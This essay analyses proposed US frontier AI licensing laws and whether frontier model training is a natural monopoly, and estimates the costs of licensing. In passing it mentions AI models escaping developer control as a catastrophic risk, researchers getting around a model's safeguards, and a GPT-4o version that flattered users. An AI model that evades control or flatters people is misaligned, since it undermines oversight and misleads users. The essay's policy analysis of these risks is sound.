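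California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. It applies to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, and the state has already opened registration for them. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

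The California and New York laws combine a test for models with a test for companies. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that they use revenue only to define a "large" frontier developer. None of the three laws caps the number of developers or gives one an exclusive right. Complying costs money, but a developer that complies can't lose its place to a better-connected rival, so Posner's entry argument doesn't apply to them.

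### Bills before Congress

Some federal bills would mainly have the government gather information. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as Rep. Whitesides's office describes it, would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to track how well AI systems can develop their successors. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal are pressing for a vote on a bill that goes at least as far. It would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

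The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would do much more, but it would not require developers to get a licence. Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced it with five cosponsors on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, a cosponsor, sets out three tiers. Any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must report on each new model at release and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer must hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor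 with continuing access to its unredacted records.

These thresholds put few burdens on newcomers, perhaps too few. A developer has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would have only the lightest duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if someone finds a way to build a dangerous model with less computation.

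The bill's strongest power is an emergency order, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, internal use or release after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the government has to justify the order. The Secretary can use this power to stop a training run that has already begun, but the bill doesn't require developers to get permission before starting one.

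The FRONTIER Act licenses only assessors. Applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are adequate. Every developer in the top tier must hire a licensed assessor, so if officials approved only a few, those licences would be valuable, and Posner's argument would apply to the market for auditing AI. Congress would get a yearly report on that market.

The assessors' standard would also matter if a later bill used it to license developers. Assessors would judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company with hundreds of millions of users can point to larger benefits than a newcomer whose model is equally safe, so licensing by this standard would favour established firms, even though it doesn't mention them.

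Rep. Ted Lieu's bill, introduced on the same day, takes a simpler approach. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that companies would need a way to shut down the most powerful models, with penalties of up to $2 million a day for failing to provide one. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The government's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies and models are covered. Requiring an off switch is a safety rule, much like requiring a guard on a widget. The bill involves no advance permission, cap or exclusive right, but its cost to small developers is hard to judge because its coverage is undecided.

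In September 2026 senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give the government more influence over the release of models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of the terms. Developers would have a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. The reported terms don't include permission before training, a cap or exclusivity. They also don't specify whether a developer must wait for approval or may release a model unless officials object, which determines whether the bill would create a licence at all. By the end of the month the talks had stalled,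 and Cruz said any committee vote would have to come after the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Two stronger bills appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it "a full-on licensing regime". It counts here as release approval, because the licence they describe applies to the finished model.

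The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The draft comes closer than any other measure here to controlling training itself because, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, CAISI could require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model.

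The effect on competition would depend on how CAISI wrote those limits. If each developer could at most double its training computation every year, a company with a tenth of the leader's computation would stay at a tenth while the rule lasted. The rule would protect the leader from being overtaken, even though the law did not limit the number of licences. A single ceiling for all developers would let the smaller company catch up.

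Hashim and colleagues count a revised FRONTIER Act as the third serious bill and describe it as the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have overridden the main duties in the three state laws, but the revised one would not override stronger state laws. Obernolte, who introduced the original, has not formally joined the revised bill. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the time its new term begins in January.

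### Federal control without a licensing law

The federal government has kept models off the market without any of these bills becoming law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals. Roll Call reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

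President Trump also signed an executive order that month setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's existing practice. If they are right, the bill might restrict entry less than that practice does, because when the qualifications are secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials have turned away a qualified developer.

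A further order in late September came with an agreement between the White House and six frontier developers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the government may let industry leaders set up their own body to write safety and security standards. Voluntary standards do not restrict entry, but if Congress later made these a condition for training or release, the companies already at the frontier would have written the entry requirements for their future rivals.

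### Proposals that go beyond the current bills

An uncapped training licence has had serious support since 2023. Anderljung and colleagues quoted Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, calling for a licensing regime that would cover the models companies were building and the computation they used. The 2026 bills concentrate on release and emergencies instead. Even the safety groups that wrote to Senate leaders in September did not ask for a training licence. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they demanded at least binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits.

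A licensing scheme could cap the number of training licences without stating a number. For instance, if only the companies that had signed the White House agreement could get approval to train, there would be six licences, no matter how many other developers were equally safe.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis explicitly proposed worldwide statutory exclusivity. An international body would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else.

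*AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. A ban that applied to everyone would leave no exclusive licence for firms to compete for. A pause could protect the current leaders if it stopped other developers from training models as capable as those already on sale.

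The last column of the table shows how Posner's reasoning applies to each measure. "None reported" means published accounts of a bill or draft mention no such provision.

| Measure and status in early December 2026 | Permission before training | Control over release | Cap or exclusive right | Does Posner's entry argument apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | No | Disclosure only | Neither | No |
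| New York RAISE Act, effective January 2027 | No | Disclosure only | Neither | No |
| Illinois SB 315, effective January 2027 | No | Disclosure, with audits from 2028 | Neither | No |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced July 2026 and since revised | No, but emergency orders can suspend development | Emergency orders | Neither | Not to developers; possibly to licensed assessors |
| Lieu's shutdown bill, introduced July 2026 | No | Off switch required; emergency shutdown orders | Neither | No, unless compliance is too costly for small developers |
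| Senate draft, talks stalled in September 2026 | None reported | Government could block unsafe models | None reported | Only if the test for blocking is vague |
| MONITOR Act, announced December 2026 | None reported | Approval required | None reported | Only if approval is discretionary or slow |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft of December 2026 | None reported, but CAISI could limit growth in capabilities or inputs | Testing before use; government could block release | None reported | Possibly, if growth limits protect the leader |
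| Development licence, proposed in 2023 | Yes | Usually paired with a deployment licence | Neither | Only if conditions are vague or very costly |
| Capped training licence, hypothetical | Yes | Depends on the law | Cap | Yes |
| Multinational AGI Consortium, proposed in 2023 | Barred to everyone else | Controlled by the consortium | Exclusive right | Yes, in full |

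## Testing whether frontier training is a natural monopoly

A law that lets only one developer train frontier models does little harm to competition if one developer would have won the market anyway. Buyers would face a single seller with or without the law, and the law would save whatever the losing developers would have spent on duplicate research. If several developers could survive, the same law would create a monopoly, along with the losses Posner described. Capping the number of licences is a milder form of the same problem, since a cap of three excludes nobody if the market can support only two developers.

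Exclusivity has a drawback even where one firm would win the market anyway, because the law would keep protecting that firm after a rival found a better method.

### The case that one firm will win

In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), Tejas Narechania argued that some AI applications may be natural monopolies, particularly where development and computation are expensive and network effects are strong. A network effect makes a product more valuable as more people use it. In AI, the first developer to reach the market would learn from its customers' data before rivals could, improve its product and so attract more customers. The cost of training would also be spread over more queries, lowering the average cost of each one. Narechania conceded that software costs little to develop compared with a power plant and its grid, so rival software firms waste less by duplicating each other's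 work. That point is weaker now that a single training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, extended the argument to the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They added that one model can serve many industries more cheaply than a separate model for each (economies of scope), and that data, chips and skilled researchers are scarce. They expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, but developers behind the frontier to face intense competition.

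*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes a market in which OpenAI no longer had the clear lead it had held fourteen months earlier. Sixteen developers had surpassed the original GPT-4. When users compared answers without set criteria, the top-ranked model had about a 55% chance of beating the second and a 58% chance of beating the fourth. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs.

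Frontier training could still be a natural monopoly despite prices that low. Developers that charge so little depend on investors to pay for their research, and the investors expect profits later. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms competed fiercely at a loss for years before a shake-out left one or a few dominant firms. They saw early signs of a shake-out in AI in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, as part of a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with two other developers.

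The number of developers that can survive depends on whether research costs or revenues grow faster. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computation for frontier models had roughly tripled every year, but they thought it unclear whether costs would outgrow revenues. Suppose that customers today pay enough above running costs to fund six research programmes. If the cost of a programme triples each year while that surplus doubles, the surplus will fund four programmes next year and fewer than three the year after.

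Crane's *Antitrust After the Coming Wave* (2024) predicts that AI, robotics and related technologies will scale almost without limit and leave a few enormous firms, which governments will regulate instead of relying on antitrust. Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) emphasises that parts of the AI supply chain are already highly concentrated. In early 2024, for example, Nvidia sold an estimated 98% of the graphics processors used in data centres. But a dominant chip supplier raises costs for every developer that buys from it, so Nvidia's dominance doesn't show that one developer can serve the whole market most cheaply.

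*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a 2024 RAND report by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, uses five criteria for natural monopoly: similar products, economies of scale, economies of scope, sunk costs and network effects. Frontier training has large sunk costs and clear economies of scale and scope. The disagreement is mostly about network effects and whether the products are similar.

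### Goldstein and Salib's reply

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) first argue that training costs are too small, relative to demand, to keep competitors out. GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train, and they cite speculation that GPT-5 cost nearer $1 billion. They compare these figures with more than 900 million ChatGPT users, perhaps $5 billion in running costs and over $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025.

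Their conclusion depends on counting only the training run. On these figures, OpenAI had about $8 billion left after running costs, enough for eight training runs at $1 billion each. But Denain and Wu put OpenAI's spending on research computation at about $5 billion in 2024, and $8 billion would fund only one programme of that size. The figures come from different years and revenue has grown since, but a company that wants to compete at the frontier has to match the whole programme. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more on computation for research and training in 2025 than on serving customers.

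Goldstein and Salib also say that natural monopoly depends mainly on the ratio of fixed cost to demand. In their example, once a ping-pong ball factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to supply more balls more cheaply than the first. This is like Joskow's example, in which unit costs rise with output. A trained model doesn't reach capacity in the same way, because its developer can copy it onto more chips. If scarcity raises the price of chips, a second developer has to pay the higher price too. One firm may therefore still be able to meet any level of demand at the lowest total cost, in which case the market would fit the textbook definition of a natural monopoly.

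The ratio does affect how many firms can survive and how much society loses by having more than one. Goldstein and Salib illustrate this with an imagined railway for which the cost of laying track halves every eight months. A second line would still waste money, but the waste would soon be trivial. The size of that waste is more useful than the definition of a natural monopoly for judging an exclusive licence. Even in a textbook natural monopoly, several developers may be worth having if the better models and lower prices that competition brings are worth more than the cost of duplicate research.

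Goldstein and Salib's main argument is about fast followers, developers that match the leading model some months later at much lower cost. They give two reasons to expect fast followers to persist. First, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level halves about every eight months. Second, capability rises slowly with computation, following a power law. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error rate is proportional to its training computation raised to the power −0.05. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computation would then make only about 12% more errors.

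The halving alone would still leave the cost of matching a six-month-old model at 59% of the original, and would take two years to cut it to an eighth. Much of the saving must therefore come from accepting a slightly worse model or from learning from the leader. Some developers learn from a rival directly by training on its model's outputs. Alpaca, an early open model, was trained this way.

The best-known follower is DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In late 2024 it reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was far better than GPT-4, which had cost over $100 million, and only slightly behind OpenAI's best model at the time. V3 came about a year and three-quarters after GPT-4's release in March 2023, though Goldstein and Salib put the gap at one year.

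Critics objected that $5 million leaves out the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this but reply that OpenAI's published figure leaves out research too. Denain and Wu's data allow a rough estimate of the totals. If the final run took the same share of research computation at DeepSeek as at Z.ai and MiniMax, DeepSeek's total was between $22 million and $41 million. OpenAI's share of about 10% would put the total for GPT-4 near $1 billion. Applying one company's share to another is crude, and these totals leave out salaries. But by these estimates, DeepSeek's model still cost less than a twentieth as much as GPT-4, so including research changes the amounts much more than the ratio between them.

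Goldstein and Salib add that anyone can now train a model as good as V3 for about $5 million, because DeepSeek has already done the research. This is only partly reassuring, because the low cost depends on DeepSeek having published its methods, and Korinek and Vipra report that fierce competition has ended the earlier habit of sharing research freely. A developer that can reproduce V3 also still has to pay for new research, or wait for someone else to publish it, before it can match the next leading model.

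**User data.** Goldstein and Salib doubt that user data creates strong network effects, because more of it brings diminishing returns and can even make a model worse. OpenAI had trouble with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, which Goldstein and Salib attribute to too much training on user preferences. Since late 2024, much of the improvement in AI has come from reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Developers need good problems and virtual environments for this more than millions of customers.

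Korinek and Vipra agree that user data is not the main source of better models, and *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) concludes that competition authorities overstate the danger of monopoly through control of data. Reinforcement learning weakens the network effect, but it adds to the fixed cost because someone has to build the virtual environments. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that data from use could matter again if, say, a model learned an electrician's work by watching video and directing a person on site.

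Goldstein and Salib expect many customers to pay for more than one AI service because the products differ. Some people prefer Claude's manner or its code, and others prefer ChatGPT for mathematics. The near-even ratings from 2024 are consistent with this, since two models will each win about half of the comparisons if half of users strongly prefer one and half the other.

Product differences and fast following protect buyers in different ways that partly conflict. A cheap follower holds down the leader's price only if buyers will accept its model as a substitute. They are likely to do so for routine work, but a company with a task that only the best model can do has no alternative. Leaders can therefore earn high margins on the hardest tasks for as long as followers can't do them.

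### Profit as a reward for research

A leader's temporary profits may be useful because they help pay for the next model. Goldstein and Salib draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argue that innovation is greatest where firms face enough competition to keep improving but not so much that they can't profit from doing so. Posner accepted similar reasoning for patents.

Goldstein and Salib think AI may already be close to this balance, with about four developers at the frontier and followers a few months behind. The leaders profit from being first, but followers soon compete that profit away, so the leaders have to keep improving. Goldstein and Salib would leave the industry alone for now, even if it proved to be a natural monopoly. They would especially avoid controls on price and quality, because a regulator would have to decide what progress should look like, and leading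 experts disagree about that. Posner gave much the same advice in 1969. Goldstein and Salib do support regulation to reduce serious risks from AI, and they set aside the question of whether slower progress would be safer.

Their argument depends on leaders earning enough to fund research, which could become hard in one of their own scenarios. They imagine four AI companies in 2045, each with $10 trillion in yearly revenue and a 1% profit margin, charging little more than the cost of running their models. Each would make a profit of $100 billion a year. If prices covered only running costs and that margin, each company would have to fund all of its research from that $100 billion.

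Statutory exclusivity would upset the balance in the opposite way, by giving the chosen developer the profit without competitive pressure. How long others were kept from building a given model would depend on how the law defined the frontier. If the exclusive right covered only models near the highest capability yet reached, others could build today's best models once the leader had developed much more capable ones. If it covered all models above a fixed capability level, others could not build them for as long as the law lasted.

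### McNish's five conditions

The textbook definition of natural monopoly covers almost all software, because writing a program is a fixed cost and each extra copy costs next to nothing. Yet nobody expects one video game to take over the whole market. In *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem* (2025), Tyler McNish therefore proposes that governments regulate an asset as a natural monopoly only if it meets five stricter conditions. He developed this test for search engines and social networks, and the table extends it to frontier models.

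| McNish's condition | Frontier models in December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale without limit, or network effects that users can't avoid by using several services | Research costs spread over any number of queries, though users can easily switch between services | Yes, because of costs |
| Little difference between products | Leading models are close in coding but further apart on some other work | Partly |
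| An asset that is separable from the rest of the business | Developers already sell other companies access to their models, but training is hard to separate from research | Unclear |
| A long enough record as an apparent natural monopoly | Different developers have led within the same few weeks | No |
| A compelling social purpose for regulation | Preventing catastrophic harm would qualify, but lower prices alone probably would not | Probably |

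All five conditions must hold, so frontier models fail the test for now. McNish bases the fourth condition partly on Posner. A government that waits may find that innovation has removed the monopoly, and if the monopoly lasts, officials will have had time to learn whether it came from low costs or unlawful conduct. McNish notes that while his article was in press, AI products transformed the market for internet search, one of his main examples.

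The third condition matters because McNish applies the test to particular assets instead of whole companies. Several firms could compete to offer better search results, but the index of web pages behind them is much harder to duplicate. Microsoft reportedly spent $4.5 billion to build an index of about 7 billion pages, while Google's covers about 45 billion. In AI, the comparable asset would be the trained model behind a chatbot or coding tool. If such a model ever met all five conditions, McNish's remedy would require its owner to give competitors access at a reasonable price, but would not forbid other developers to train their own.

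### The market in December 2026

The lead moved quickly between companies in the autumn of 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), when only selected users had access to it. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis then ranked first. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and it ranked third, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) reports that Neon performed about as well as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at roughly half the cost per task. Customers who want code therefore have a real alternative to the top-ranked model.

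The gap between models can be wider on harder work. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 matched or beat a human professional on 41.3% of a set of real freelance projects, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so on about 21%. OpenAI has since released a newer model, so the gap may already be smaller. But for some of those projects, a buyer in early November may have had only one model that could do the job.

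Prices have fallen quickly on every measure. The OECD's price index for language models, published in *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026), fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. The fall is much steeper for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can do a given task. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) reports that the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Customers' bills may not fall as fast, because AI agents use far more text per task than chatbots do.

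Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they look. A monopolist whose costs fall will usually cut its price too, as AT&T did, because the extra sales become more profitable. Comparing prices with running costs is more informative. If costs fall thirteenfold and prices only twofold, the seller is keeping most of the gain.

Followers also still constrain the leaders. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the frontier. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and good enough, according to a congressional report described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026).

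This competition depends partly on government policy. The same congressional report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Since 19 November, a new American rule has restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely. There may be good security reasons for restrictions like these, but they would give the leading American developers longer to charge high prices before a follower caught up.

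On present evidence, an exclusive right to frontier training would end competition among at least three strong developers. Some of their research is surely duplicated, and a single project could avoid that cost. But customers would lose the alternatives they have now, and developers would no longer put pressure on each other.

### How to tell if the market is tipping

A few weeks at the top of a ranking prove little either way. The market would more likely be tipping if one developer stayed ahead through several generations of models while followers took longer and longer to catch up. It would also raise prices relative to its running costs without losing many customers, and other developers would give up frontier training because they could no longer pay for it. Market share alone could mislead because, as Korinek and Vipra warn, customers' inertia protects a dominant firm. A developer might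 keep most of its users even when rivals had equally good models at similar cost. That would be a reason to make switching easier, but it wouldn't show that one firm could serve everyone most cheaply.

Using AI to do AI research could let one developer dominate the market. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best internal model improves its next model faster than its rivals can. The lead grows with each round, as long as further progress doesn't become too difficult too quickly. Goldstein and Salib's reply does little to address this possibility, because their argument that rivals can quickly follow a leader assumes that methods and computation spread fast enough.

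The effect depends on who gets faster. Suppose a follower is six months behind and the leader begins to progress at twice the follower's speed. After a year, the follower would need 18 months at its own pace to reach the leader's current position. If the follower also doubles its speed, it can cover the original six-month gap in three months.

The leader has already begun to speed up. The evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. To show that the market was tipping, one would also need evidence that OpenAI, Google and the followers were not speeding up as much.

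Public rankings may be late to show whether frontier training is a natural monopoly. Leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell, and a developer could use such a model for its own research for months before any customer or independent tester saw it. Rivals can buy access to a released model to speed up their own work, but they can't do that with a model its developer keeps to itself. The most useful test would therefore compare how fast developers progress internally, which outsiders can measure only with the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR. Even with that access, the public may not learn much. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

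## Estimating what a licence would cost

At least three strong developers compete at the frontier, so a law that reduced their number would cost buyers something. The estimate has six parts, and Posner's 1974 formula covers only the first two. He noted that his figures left out the cost of running the regulatory agencies, and the formula has no term for a product that never reaches the market.

| Cost | What to measure | Licences that cause it |
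|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | Price relative to running cost, adjusted for quality | Capped licences and statutory exclusivity; uncapped licences with expensive conditions |
| Rent-seeking | Spending on lobbying, hearings and lawsuits, by losers as well as winners | Capped licences and exclusivity; any licence with vague conditions |
| Compliance and administration | Developers' testing and staff time, plus the agency's budget | All |
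| Delay | Months of waiting, multiplied by what users would have gained in each | Any licence that makes developers wait for a decision |
| Lost innovation | New developers and products, compared with a similar market that has no licence | Mostly capped licences and exclusivity |
| Outdated rules | All of the above, in the years after the original danger has gone | Any licence without an end date |

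### An $18 billion illustration

Every figure in this example is illustrative. Suppose frontier developers would have revenue of $100 billion a year at the competitive price, a capped licence raises the price by 20%, and the elasticity of demand is 1, so sales fall by 20%. The deadweight loss is then $2 billion. Developers earn $16 billion in extra profit by collecting the additional 20% on the remaining four-fifths of sales. If they spend all of that profit on winning and keeping licences, society loses $18 billion a year. With an elasticity of 2, sales fall by 40%, the deadweight loss is $4 billion, the extra profit is $12 billion and the total loss is $16 billion.

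| Dissipation rate | Yearly loss, elasticity 1 | Yearly loss, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| 0.25 | $6 billion | $7 billion |
| 0.5 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.75 | $14 billion | $13 billion |
| 1 | $18 billion | $16 billion |

Doubling the elasticity never changes the total by more than $2 billion, while the dissipation rate can change it by $12 billion or more. So on this method, the estimate depends mostly on the dissipation rate, which is the number economists know least about.

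There is a complication that makes the dissipation rate matter less. The formula assumes a starting price equal to running cost, which frontier developers can't afford to charge. Suppose that running costs are half of the competitive price. Each dollar of lost sales then also loses 50 cents that would have gone towards research or profit, which adds $10 billion to the deadweight loss and brings it to $12 billion. Developers' income above running costs rises only from $50 billion to $56 billion, so they have just $6 billion to fight over. The total at full dissipation is still $18 billion, but the loss with no rent-seeking at all is now $12 billion instead of $2 billion. (With an elasticity of 2, the same price rise would cut that income to $42 billion, so developers would not want it.)

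A cap might also save money by ending duplicate research. If the excluded developer had been spending $10 billion a year repeating what others had already done, the saving would offset most of the $12 billion. But if its research would have produced something new, much of that apparent saving would be a loss.

The price rise itself is hard to observe, because nobody can see what developers would have charged without the licence. Comparing prices before and after licensing would mislead, because prices in this market fall so quickly. If prices fell by 30% in the first year of licensing but would otherwise have halved, buyers would be paying 40% more because of the licence.

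A seller with few rivals can also make its product worse instead of raising its price. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a developer that sells other companies access to its AI while competing with them with its own application. The developer can give these companies slower responses or fewer features, or reserve its best model for chosen partners. In the model, this is most profitable when the developer earns a high margin on its own application, and less profitable when customers can easily switch. A capped licence would leave them fewer alternatives. Besanson's calculations suggest that rules against such discrimination could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year, though he intends this only as an order of magnitude. A price index would miss the loss unless it adjusted for quality.

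As for rent-seeking, visible political spending is tiny compared with a prize of $16 billion. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. That is about 0.6% of the prize, but it isn't a measure of the dissipation rate, because no current bill offers a capped licence and political donations don't include the cost of lawyers, consultants and executives' time.

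Posner's discussion of the "social responsibility" of large companies gives a reason to doubt that a protected developer would spend its profits on safety. If a firm has already spent the expected profit on getting its monopoly, it needs that profit to recover the money, and any rise in its costs could put it at risk of bankruptcy. He allowed an exception where the outcome of the contest for the monopoly was uncertain, because the winner of a contest with many losers would have profit to spare.

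### Compliance and administration

Shepherd's figure for American utilities, less than 0.2% of revenue, gives a rough starting point for direct costs. On $100 billion of annual revenue, that would be under $200 million a year. The true cost for AI could be much higher, because utility commissions mostly checked accounts, whereas an AI agency would have to compete with developers to hire people who can test models.

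The more common objection is that compliance would be harder for small developers to afford. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made this objection at the start of December to a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as calling the burdens "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and saying that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh most on small developers.

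Whether small developers would face those costs depends on the threshold. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, reserves its expensive duties for companies with large revenues and research budgets. According to VandeHei and Allen, safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A law that exempts small models avoids most of the cost that Sacks describes but does not address any risk those models carry.

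The cost also depends on how often developers are checked. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal under which large developers would hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Illinois will require an annual audit.

Agencies also have to choose how precisely to write the conditions. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules, such as a required test protocol, with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe. Specific rules are cheaper to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting with principles and close oversight, then moving towards rules as knowledge improves. This advice assumes that developers can cope with the uncertainty,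 which is more likely to be true of OpenAI than of a company with 30 employees. The advice also conflicts with Posner's reasoning, which favours precise conditions.

A licence that covered a fixed level of capability would become more expensive to enforce over time. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an AI as Normal Technology essay from when GPT-4 led the field, argues that falling training costs would force governments into ever more intrusive surveillance of data centres, and that licensing would gain a few years at most. If the cost of reaching a given level halves every eight months, as Epoch AI researchers have estimated, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost $125 million in two years and about $16 million in four, which far more organisations can afford. An agency could avoid the rising cost of enforcement by raising its threshold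 as the frontier advanced, but then it would stop controlling models it had once judged dangerous.

### Delay and missing products

Deadweight loss does not measure the cost of delay, because it includes only lost sales of a product that already exists. Suppose a new model would be worth $10 billion a year more to its users than anything they can already buy. Delaying it by three months would cost them $2.5 billion, even if the price never changes. That is more than the whole deadweight loss in the first version of the example above.

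A rule that prevents a product from ever appearing causes a larger loss than a higher price does. In the widget market, charging 7 cents instead of 4 wasted $50, but forbidding widgets would have wasted all $350 of their value. Nobody would know the equivalent figure for an AI product that never appeared, because it would have no price, sales or users to survey.

The summer of 2026 gave some idea of the harm from delaying a model's release. The export controls kept Anthropic's Claude Fable off the market for weeks, and OpenAI delayed a launch, reportedly at the White House's request. When Fable came back, it had new guardrails and more requests went to weaker models, so customers lost some quality as well as time. In a commentary, the Cato Institute complained that nobody outside knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The institute opposes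 formal pre-approval of AI, but it judged this informal version worse because a formal process would at least have required published reasons and a chance to appeal.

Part of what Anthropic lost went to its competitors. BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?* reports that Cohere, a Canadian developer, received a "huge number" of enquiries after the withdrawal. Revenue that moves from one developer to another is a transfer, so the loss to society is the difference in value between what customers had and what they could switch to, plus the cost of switching.

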